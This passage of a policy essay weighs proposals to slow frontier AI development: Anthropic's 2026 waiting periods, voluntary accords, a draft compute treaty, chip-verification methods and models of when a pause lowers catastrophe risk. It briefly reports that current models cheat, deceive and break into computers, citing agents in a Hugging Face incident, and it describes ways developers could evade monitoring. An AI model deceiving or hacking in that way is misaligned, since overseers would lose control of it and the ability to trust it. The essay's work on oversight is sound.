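Investors' reaction is harder to predict. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on 30 November, the day Amodei announced a six-week delay in training the company's next model. The rise is some evidence against the assumption that investors will punish any company that slows down, though one morning's price doesn't show that they welcome restraint, and a delay this short is far from a halt.

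### What Anthropic did in November 2026

Amodei announced several steps that day that Anthropic was taking without waiting for its rivals. The one that limits capability growth most directly is a waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. The aim is to keep each new model from being used immediately to develop its successor. Researchers can still use older models for that work, and the commitment doesn't prevent them from using the new one for safety work.

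Lifland's group estimates that such a wait, applied to each new model throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Safety work could lower the risk only slightly in that time, as with a one-month lead.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, uses a simpler calculation than Lifland and gets a longer delay, partly because he assumes that all progress stops during each wait. He supposes that six more generations of models remain before Anthropic loses control, so waiting 14 days for each gives a total of 84 days. He still finds the promise hopelessly inadequate, since the company could instead stop building something that might kill everyone.

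Amodei recommends that the whole industry start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group expects that to delay the same two milestones by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. Häggström concludes that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that its competitors will do the same. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delay unconditionally. Amodei has said that the 14-day wait may get longer over time, but for now Anthropic accepts only that shorter wait on its own and leaves the longer one for the whole industry to adopt together.

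Anthropic has also delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This also slows capability growth, but only slightly, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland's group estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, and thinks this is a slight underestimate. The larger benefit may be to security. Amodei says the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

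Anthropic had also postponed full internal use of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. The postponement could slow capability research if the company's researchers would otherwise have used the model for it. Pausing a release mainly protects people outside the company and does little to slow the training of the next model.

Anthropic agreed in October to an independent assessment by METR. METR's evaluators can find dangers and tell the public about them, but this doesn't slow AI development by itself. A bad report might slow it indirectly, by leading Anthropic to delay a model or by giving rivals enough confidence to slow down too.

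Amodei hopes responsible practices will spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few have done this, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This could well work for outside evaluators, which a rival can accept without falling far behind. It is less likely to work for a long pause, because a rival that keeps going gains ground on the company that paused.

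None of the November steps is a conditional pause of the kind Irving describes. Anthropic has said it will extend the pre-training delay beyond January if its safety and security work has not progressed enough. The extension depends on Anthropic's own progress, so a rival can't prolong it by slowing down too.

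## Can companies and governments hold back together?

If every developer able to build an unsupervisable AI agreed to hold back and kept the agreement, the futility objection would fail, because no rival would be left to build the AI anyway. The lost-benefits objection would remain, since the world would still have to wait longer for the AI's cures.

Promises alone aren't enough. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a developer could expect 47.5 if both held back, 64 if it raced while the other held back, and 31.5 if both raced, so each had a reason to break its word. But suppose each developer has a chance *d* of catching the other racing in secret, and starts racing too when it does. A developer that cheats can then expect

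64 × (1 − *d*) + 31.5 × *d*

This is less than 47.5 if *d* is above about 51%, so the agreement could hold even if inspectors missed almost half of all cheating. How much cheating they need to catch depends on what happens after they catch it.

| What happens once a cheat is caught | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| Both race on equal terms | 51% |
| Both race, but the cheat's head start gives it a 60% chance of winning | 60% |
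| Both race on equal terms, and the cheat pays a penalty worth 10 | 39% |

Slow detection weakens an agreement, but a penalty such as losing access to AI chips can make up for mediocre inspections. In the assurance game, nobody gains by cheating, so inspectors only have to reassure each side that the other has stopped.

A real agreement needs four things that the example takes for granted:

- **A definition of what the parties must limit.** "Slowing down" could mean smaller training runs, longer gaps between models, or less use of AI in AI research.
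- **Enough participants.** If one capable developer stays outside, the others still face a rival.
- **Verification**, the means by which the parties check that the others are keeping the agreement.
- **A response to cheating**, even if it is only the freedom to resume.

### What companies and governments signed in 2026

The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* asks for tools for slowing down but binds nobody. Its signatories include Amodei and senior scientists at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, so some of the people asking for these tools would have to obey the limits. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing such tools before the government gets involved.

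In September, Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, those governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, but the other two bound no one at the time.

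ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Microsoft's Satya Nadella also supported the call to slow down, while Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, disagreed. These endorsements do not oblige any company to slow down.

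Huang did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team and an outside auditor should each check that the monitoring works, and an independent committee of the board should oversee all of this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

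The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding. Amodei described it as only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). That seems right, because a company could have all four layers in place and still train more capable models as fast as it liked.

The talks between the United States and China have produced less. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomes the steps the White House took after a state visit in September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could keep one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it wouldn't limit either country's AI. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed, but gave no details. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent,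 said the two countries had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government included that agreement in a written statement after the talks.

President Macron of France hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text and lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are on both lists, and the United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither.

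Under the Paris Call, developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks. They also commit to having a way to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, a commitment that would have covered the research model in the Hugging Face incident. But they promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the text does not specify who decides that. Governments commit to giving whistleblowers a confidential way to report dangers. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak.

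None of these documents limits how capable a model may be or how fast it may improve, and none carries a penalty. They therefore do little to answer the futility objection. They may still be useful later, because an agreement that did set limits would need evaluators, whistleblower channels and a hotline.

### Competition law and profit

The companies haven't agreed on a limit partly because doing so might be illegal. American competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to produce less, and good intentions are a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, unsafe buildings, but the court held that Congress had decided in favor of competition and the engineers couldn't overrule it.

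Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption from competition law before working on safety. Both can be right, since the law is unlikely to stop companies from sharing safety methods or individually giving evaluators access. A joint promise to train smaller models would be much riskier legally. Congress could exempt such a promise, or set the limit itself so that the companies wouldn't need to agree on one.

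Profit is harder to deal with, because an agreement removes only part of the pressure. A company doesn't lose customers to a rival under the same limit, but its investors have paid for growth and may want it even if nobody else is growing. Martin cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure could reach 2.5% of US output next year, so a slowdown could hurt the whole economy. That gives a government its own reason to refuse.

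Martin also sees a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that somebody will eventually invent whatever can be invented. This is the futility objection applied to agreements, which can always collapse. It is a good argument against relying on a permanent ban, but a much weaker one against a limit lasting a few years, because safety researchers could use those years even if the agreement later failed.

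### Amodei's principles for a law

At the end of November, Amodei proposed five principles for US legislation on the most advanced AI. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets them out:

1. A company must assess the risks each time it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organizations they license, must test each model. The government may block a release, and may also block training or internal use.
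3. Every frontier company must admit embedded evaluators.
4. A "speed limit" must prevent full recursive self-improvement, for example by making companies wait before they use a much more capable model to improve the next one.
5. The law must moderate the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry.

Parekh describes the fifth principle as a set of capability thresholds. A company could not train or deploy a model beyond a threshold until its safety and security had improved to match.

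A law like this would come much closer to a working agreement than the accord does. It would cover every American company at the frontier, evaluators would check compliance, and the government could stop a company that broke the rules. Amodei argues for compulsion on the grounds that a single defecting company is enough to put the public at risk. But nobody has yet defined which capabilities would count as a threshold or how much safety they would require, and companies will fight over both.

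The law is also limited because it doesn't apply abroad. Amodei would deal with China by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off Chinese access to foreign data centres, protecting models from theft and cracking down on distillation. These measures are meant to keep Chinese developers behind while American ones slow down. If Chinese developers are about eight months behind now, American companies could use some of that time for safety, and perhaps more if the controls widen the gap. A longer slowdown would require China to slow down too.

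Whether Congress will pass such a law is uncertain. Democrats take control of both houses in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects Trump's administration to veto anything they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

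### Who watches the companies

Embedded evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops. They could watch a training run in progress, ask the engineers about it, and compare what the company does with what it has promised. An outsider who receives only the finished model can do none of this. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

Karpf replies that the government requires banks to accept supervisors and can impose heavy fines, whereas a company that invites an evaluator in can ask them to leave. He also worries about pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he thinks evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the employees beside them will end up applying to join the company. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from the company's investors. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen,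 the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

He objects more broadly to letting the leading company set the pace. He thinks all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic would abandon them if they got in its way. This objection has some merit, because a slowdown that preserves the companies' ranking benefits whichever is first, and a law requiring what Anthropic already does would burden its rivals more than Anthropic.

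The November proposals meet part of the objection Karpf made in September. They would make evaluators compulsory, let the government block Anthropic's own training, and impose a longer wait than Anthropic has accepted for itself. They leave open who would pay the evaluators. A law could fund them through a tax on the companies and bar evaluators from working for any of those companies for some years afterwards. Anthropic's interest in the outcome is also a reason for someone else to write the thresholds, but not a reason to think a slowdown would be bad. Karpf himself wants stricter government regulation.

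Employees may know about a project that the company has hidden from its evaluators, and any one of them could reveal it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to work well, partly because they can uncover almost any kind of violation. These methods matter most for research that needs few chips and so leaves little physical trace.

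### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

Verification between countries would probably start with chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized ones and only a few companies can make them. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, which can be hard to spot, and a developer may be able to spread one training run over many sites.

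The simplest method needs no new technology. Inspectors visit each data centre, count the chips, and install cameras to confirm that none are removed. But both countries would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most valuable buildings.

A chip could also prove its location remotely by answering messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret key. If someone extracted the key, a small device near the server could answer in the chip's place while the chip worked elsewhere.

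Inspectors would need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. A data centre could keep a record of every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample to check that the results match. They would then add up the chip-hours they couldn't confirm and work out whether these were enough for a forbidden training run. But rerunning a job means handing over the code and data, which companies want to keep secret. The reruns would have to happen in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak.

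Two other methods reveal less. One is to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside. They could still answer users' questions, because text contains little data, but they couldn't take part efficiently in a large training run, which requires chips to exchange huge amounts of it. The other method is to put a secure processor next to each chip to record samples of its memory, and to enclose both in a casing that destroys the chip if anyone opens it.

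Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that a version of the secure processor could be ready in under two years, but that most of the methods they examined needed years of development. They remain hopeful because physical access can often replace missing technology. That is plausible, but any verification in the near future would then depend on governments' willingness to let inspectors in.

### A draft treaty and what could escape it

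In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty for MIRI, to be led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations in total, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. The limit is strict enough to rule out the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing AI, so the treaty would preserve most present benefits while giving up future ones.

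Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored building. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half its maximum, they would need four years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A hundred hidden groups of 16, costing only $50 million, could get there in about two weeks if they worked together as well as chips in one building. In practice, slow connections between the sites would delay them, but better methods for spreading training across sites would make this kind of cheating easier.

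Cheating could also happen inside a monitored building. Suppose it has 10,000 chips of the same speed and inspectors can confirm 95% of what they do. The remaining 5% could complete a forbidden training run in about 46 days. Inspectors would therefore have to be very thorough, or combine their checks with limits on the connections between chips.

Better training methods are a deeper problem. The number of operations needed to reach a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anybody could then train it without approval. A single idea can also bring a large drop, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did when it cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

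For this reason the treaty also forbids research towards more capable general AI, while allowing narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues would enforce the ban with interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. I find this the least convincing part of the draft, because an idea in a researcher's head is harder to inspect than a stock of chips.

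A country that broke the treaty would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, the other members could take further steps to disrupt its work. A country that refused to join would get no chips. Scher and colleagues think the treaty would have been technically sufficient in November 2025, though they saw no political will for it. They admit that world leaders might have to choose between the risk that a secret project would succeed and the risk of abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

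### The treaty the Soviet Union broke

A great power has secretly broken this kind of agreement before. In November 1969, President Nixon ended America's biological weapons programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Both countries then joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. It opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975.

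The convention was weak on three of the four things an agreement needs. It defines what is forbidden largely by purpose, so a vat of anthrax bacteria that is illegal in a weapons plant can be legal in a vaccine factory. It did not provide for inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

The Soviet government expanded its programme after signing the convention. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists found the story credible. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik,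 who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their old facilities in 1991. The lack of inspections thus let the Soviet Union cheat and let Soviet scientists think that everybody else did too.

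Sceptics can fairly use this case against any AI treaty that relies on trust, but it is poor evidence against one with inspectors. Frontier AI is also easier to detect, at least for now. Bacteria can multiply in equipment that any vaccine factory might own, whereas frontier AI needs thousands of chips, which come from a few suppliers and use a lot of electricity.

In other ways the comparison is too favorable to an AI treaty. Biological weapons were of doubtful military use, so the Soviet Union gained little from them. A country that secretly built the first superhuman AI might gain an enormous advantage or cause a global catastrophe. Fourteen years would also be far too long to wait for a defector to reveal a secret AI project. Tens of thousands of people kept the Soviet program secret for that long, which makes it less likely that interviews and whistleblowers would expose forbidden AI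 research, at least in a closed society.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists had more success with a pause. In 1973, Herbert Boyer, Stanley Cohen and their colleagues showed how to join pieces of DNA from different organisms and copy them in bacteria. The joined DNA is called recombinant DNA. Other scientists soon worried that someone might accidentally create a bacterium that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics.

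In July 1974, eleven leading researchers, including Boyer and Cohen, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied, although no one could force them to.

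The letter also called for a conference, which took place at Asilomar in California in February 1975. About 150 people attended, most of them scientists. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside. A few experiments would remain off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules for all the research it funded. The NIH relaxed the rules as experience suggested that the dangers were smaller than people had feared.

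This pause had two features that an AI agreement could copy. It was defined narrowly enough that scientists could tell whether a planned experiment was covered. It also led to a meeting about the conditions for resuming, so nobody had to give up the research indefinitely. Its leaders had something to lose, because Boyer and Cohen were ahead of everyone else in the field. They didn't give up everything, though, since Stanford University applied for a patent on their method during the pause.

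The comparison fails mainly because the researchers faced so little competition. Most worked at universities, knew one another and depended on public money, and the first company built on the technique, Genentech, wasn't founded until 1976. As competition grew, it put pressure on even the official rules. In 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, that was racing to copy the rat insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team said it destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material. AI companies are under far more competitive pressure, and they would lose much more from a seven-month pause.

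The scientists' pause also didn't bind governments. While Western biologists were putting off experiments that would make bacteria resistant to antibiotics, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret programme with that as one of its aims. A voluntary pause can work well among people who trust one another, but it doesn't stop a state that wants what the paused experiments would produce.

### Distrust between the United States and China

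Amodei suggests starting with agreements that require less trust. According to ABC News, he thinks the most feasible is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter an attack. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

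A speed limit on AI would be harder to verify than the missile treaties were. In 1972, each side could count the other's missile silos from space, so neither had to admit inspectors. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether its chips are running existing models for customers or training a new one. Inspectors who could tell might also learn how the models work, and a government may fear such espionage more than cheating.

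Amodei's support for export controls on China is in some tension with his proposal for a speed limit. Export controls make verification easier, as Scher and Thiergart point out, because fewer countries have enough chips to matter. But they also give China a reason to distrust a speed limit. A country that is behind and can't buy the best chips may see the limit as a way to keep it behind, especially if the leading American company proposes it.

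China could still prefer the limit if it thought the race was likely to end in catastrophe, or if the United States offered something in return, such as chips for use in monitored data centres. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up America's lead, which may be necessary for China to take part. Amodei wants the United States to reach an agreement while keeping its lead.

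## When should a pause come, and could it make matters worse?

Developers and governments that agreed to hold back would still have to choose when to do it. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading companies stopped. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time.

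### What to do with the extra time

The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or do much deception or hacking. Amodei compares addressing their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do cheat, deceive and break into computers, as the Hugging Face agents did, so researchers can study those failures directly and test remedies. Amodei also wants the extra time for public debate about how society should use AI.

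The comparison with bacteria is persuasive about alignment experiments, but a pause can serve other purposes. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, says that safe development depends on knowing how to build more capable AI safely, being able to measure the danger, and being able to hold AI back when necessary. Weak models were of little use for learning to build more capable AI safely, but governments could have worked on the ability to hold AI back in 2023 by training inspectors and developing ways to track chips, which still needed years of work in 2024. An agreement would also have needed fewer signatures, since only a few companies were close to GPT-4.

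Governments could have done all this without a pause, so it is a better argument for preparing early than for pausing early. A pause would have given governments and the public practice at stopping. The institutions for it would now exist, and people would know it was possible. But going through something once can also make people less willing to repeat it. Governments learned how to impose lockdowns in 2020, and many people who lived through them would resist another. A pause in AI training would disturb far fewer lives, so it would probably cause less resentment.

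Another worry is that an early call for a pause discredits later ones. A participant in the online discussion *AI pause can be the best course of action* imagined a campaign that failed, after which OpenAI released GPT-5, nothing terrible happened and the idea was ridiculed. The 2023 campaign did fail, and GPT-5 came out in 2025 without a catastrophe. Yet in 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for the means to slow down, and several of their chief executives agreed. The prediction looks wrong about failed campaigns, but an actual pause that seemed pointless might do more damage, because people would have given up benefits for it.

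### A model of early and late pauses

The best argument for waiting to pause is that researchers learn most from the most advanced AI. Alexander (2026) gives this reason in *Against SURA* for wanting safety-minded companies to wait until the last moment to use their lead. Bostrom's assumption that safety work speeds up once the AI exists also supports waiting.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) works out when a later pause is better. His model starts when AI can do all software engineering and ends when it beats the best human experts at almost every intellectual task. In the model, a company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research.

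Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 at the rate

φ(*F*) × √(*xK*)

where *K* is the company's computing power and *x* is the share that goes to capability research. Quadrupling that computing power doubles the pace. φ also rises with capability, because better models do faster research.

Safety knowledge, *S*, starts at 0 and grows each month by an amount that depends on how productive safety research is and how much computing power it gets. Safety research normally gets 5% of the company's computing power. Because extra computing power brings diminishing returns, raising that share to 100% makes *S* grow only 2.7 times as fast.

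The hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, here a permanent loss of human control, if none has happened yet:

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × growth rate of *F*] × e^(−*S*)

The term *h*(*F*) is the danger of running a model of a given capability, which accumulates for as long as the model is in use. The term *k*(*F*) is the danger of each step to a stronger model, which depends on how far the company advances, not how fast. Slowing down therefore adds to the danger of running models and leaves the danger of advancing unchanged, unless researchers use the time to gain safety knowledge, which reduces both.

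Suppose a pause adds *m* of safety knowledge a month. Let *A* be the total hazard still to come and *w* the monthly hazard of running the current model. If development later resumes at its old pace, a short pause lowers the risk when

*m* × *A* > *w*

If researchers learn nothing, *m* is zero and the pause only adds danger, which is Amodei's point about 2023.

For his numerical case, Gan uses estimates from the AI Futures Project, Lifland's group. At full speed, this stretch of development takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, which corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39 (1 − e^(−1.39) = 75%). Safety research at its usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard each month. If the company instead pauses for 12 months at the start and moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety, it learns 2.16 times as fast. The pause then removes 89% of the later hazard,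 cutting it from 1.39 to 0.15. Waiting adds only 0.01, because the first model is not very dangerous. The total is 0.16, or a 15% chance of catastrophe.

| Start of the 12-month pause | Hazard before the pause | During it | After it | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | – | – | – | 75% |
| Month 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 15% |
| Month 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 25% |
| Month 15 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 50% |

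The last two rows apply Gan's formulas to later dates. By month 15 the company has already taken a good part of the risk without the extra knowledge, and it then spends a year running a much more dangerous model.

A later pause beats an earlier one only if

extra protection after the later date > protection lost between the two dates + extra danger during the pause

A later pause can be better than an immediate one if better models make safety research more productive and early lessons don't carry over to later models. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of what researchers learn at the start is useless by then, the best time to pause is month 9.2. Waiting until then reduces the risk only slightly, to 27% from 30% with an immediate pause. If only one of these assumptions holds, pausing at the start is best or almost exactly as good as pausing at the best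 date.

Gan also asks whether a government could promise to limit both risk and delay. Suppose it promises to keep the hazard below about 5% a month and to delay no advance by more than a year. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as in his main case, no plan can meet both limits. If it is at least 69% as productive, the company can spend a year on safety research alone and then repeat the original schedule. Its computing power will have quadrupled by then, so the schedule will take an eighth of that power instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. At 69%, this plan leaves an 8% risk. Customers receive nothing for 30 months, so they lose 13% of the value of five years' service.

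These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan chose his figure to match another AI Futures Project estimate, that strict safety rules would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. Other estimates of the danger are much lower, with medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. But the overall level of risk doesn't affect the best starting date. The case for pausing early depends more on the assumption that safety lessons from one model still work on much stronger ones.

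### Stopping without knowing where the danger starts

A company in the model knows what month it is, but a real company can't be sure how close it is to dangerous AI. Häggström compares the industry to someone driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is proposing to drive a little slower when the driver should stop. A last-moment pause has the same problem, because someone has to recognize the last moment and stop in time. Negotiating a joint pause could take months or years.

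In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks superintelligence could arrive around early 2028 if nobody slows down. He concludes that avoiding catastrophe may require a pause or aggressive pacing within six to twelve months, unless the leading company solves alignment during a rapid acceleration. If his dates are roughly right, even the "early" pause in Gan's model would have to come soon.

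A company that pauses alone still has a reason to delay its pause, since it can use up its lead only once. A joint pause doesn't have that limit, so starting early is more attractive, but the pause may also need to be long. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, whereas Amodei hopes a year or two could achieve a great deal. If Lifland is right, getting China to take part matters more than starting at the perfect time.

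### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several are political, such as extremism, a backlash from the industry, and rules that create paperwork without making anyone safer. The larger dangers are that work moves to less careful developers, that AI leaps forward when the pause ends, that enforcement gives someone too much power, and that the pause never ends.

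A ban in one country could send researchers and investors to another. A ban that exempted national security could push research into military laboratories, where it would have more destructive uses and less public scrutiny. Such exemptions are common. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, does not cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

How much a pause helps foreign rivals depends on its length. Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, argues that American companies could slow down for about a month without risking their lead over China. A reader replied that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released on 23 October, scored 162 on Epoch AI's index, a score an American model had first passed exactly six months earlier. With a six-month lead, a month's pause would leave most of it, but a year's pause would probably erase it unless China paused too.

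Governments could reduce this danger by applying the same limits to military projects and sending inspectors with security clearance. Companies could move their capability researchers to safety work, as Irving proposes, so that fewer would leave for a rival. Neither measure would stop a foreign government determined to continue.

### The jump when a pause ends

If companies kept buying chips during a pause, they could train a far stronger model as soon as the pause ended. Suppose their computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, and better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. After a two-year pause, a company would have 16 times the computing power and use it nine times as efficiently, which multiplies its effective computing power by 144. People would meet the new AI without having had time to adapt to intermediate versions.

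In Gan's model, a one-year pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points if development then resumes with a larger stock of chips, even when researchers learn nothing during the pause. The company passes through the later, more dangerous stages faster and so spends less time running dangerous models. But a pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the company spends the year running a more dangerous model.

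The result depends on Gan's assumption that moving to a stronger model is equally dangerous at any speed. That seems doubtful, because a sudden jump gives people less time to notice a failure in one model before they build the next. Gan accepts that catching up quickly could then add risk.

Ending the pause gradually would help. An agreement could limit the share of chips that companies use for capability research, so that they don't bring in all their new chips at once and progress resumes at its old pace. In Gan's case, that share is an eighth after a year's pause. Limits on buying chips would also make the jump smaller, but methods would still improve, and a long enough pause could end with dangerous AI running on ordinary computers.

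### Power in the hands of the enforcers

A government that tracked chips and inspected data centres to enforce a pause could use the same powers to punish a company it disliked or to keep the best AI for itself. Parekh (2026) recalls in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's. The episode shows how fast a government can act against a company, which is reassuring in an emergency but worrying if the government has other motives.

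The companies could gain power too. Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, argues that once the government accepts that superintelligence threatens human survival, it will have to exempt the largest companies from competition law. They could then stop competing with one another and be protected from China. He is right that they would benefit from such a deal, but that doesn't make a limit any less necessary.

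Inspections need not lead to a police state. International inspectors have checked chemical plants since 1997, and nuclear sites for much longer, without controlling ordinary life in the countries they visit. AI inspectors could likewise concentrate on a few chip suppliers and large data centres. But as better methods let people train dangerous models on fewer chips, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller computers, so a pause that was easy to enforce at first could require much more surveillance after ten years.

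A law could limit these powers by letting companies appeal to a court, requiring inspectors to publish their decisions, and making the powers expire unless the legislature renews them. Any exemption from competition law should cover only agreed safety limits and leave companies competing on price. New companies should be able to enter the market on the same terms, or the pause would protect the companies already ahead.

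### Whether a pause would ever end

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (30 November 2026), wolajacy argued that a pause now would probably bring an "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest. In this account, AI progress comes from steadily improving chips and rapidly growing investment. Investment depends on momentum, and investors who had lost confidence might not return, which would leave only the slower improvement in chips. For wolajacy, never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk of extinction, because everyone alive would eventually die without it.

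Grace (2026) had taken the opposite view on 10 November, in *Live disagreements with people around me*. She thinks there is little risk of AI development staying paused for an extremely long time, because people won't forget about something so valuable. She compares this worry to a person on fire refusing water for fear of never being warm again. She also thinks the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating it too little.

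Even a temporary AI winter would do harm. If computing power doubled every two years instead of every six months, growth that now takes two years would take eight. Suppose this delayed AI by six years, and that AI would have prevented half of all deaths during that time. About 186 million more people would die, equal to the expected deaths from a 2.3-percentage-point increase in extinction risk. A pause that reduced extinction risk by more than that would still save lives overall.

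A permanent ban would be far worse on Bostrom's figures of 1,400 more years of life after a successful launch and 40 without one. Suppose a pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, but has a chance *q* of becoming permanent. Leaving aside deaths during the pause, it raises life expectancy if

(1 − *q*) × 90% × 1,400 + *q* × 40 > 80% × 1,400

The pause is worthwhile when *q*, the chance that it becomes permanent, is below about 11%. So Grace can't dismiss the stakes of too much restraint if it might last forever, and her argument depends heavily on her claim that it probably wouldn't. If supervised AI could eventually provide half of the extra years, the pause would be worthwhile up to a *q* of 26%.

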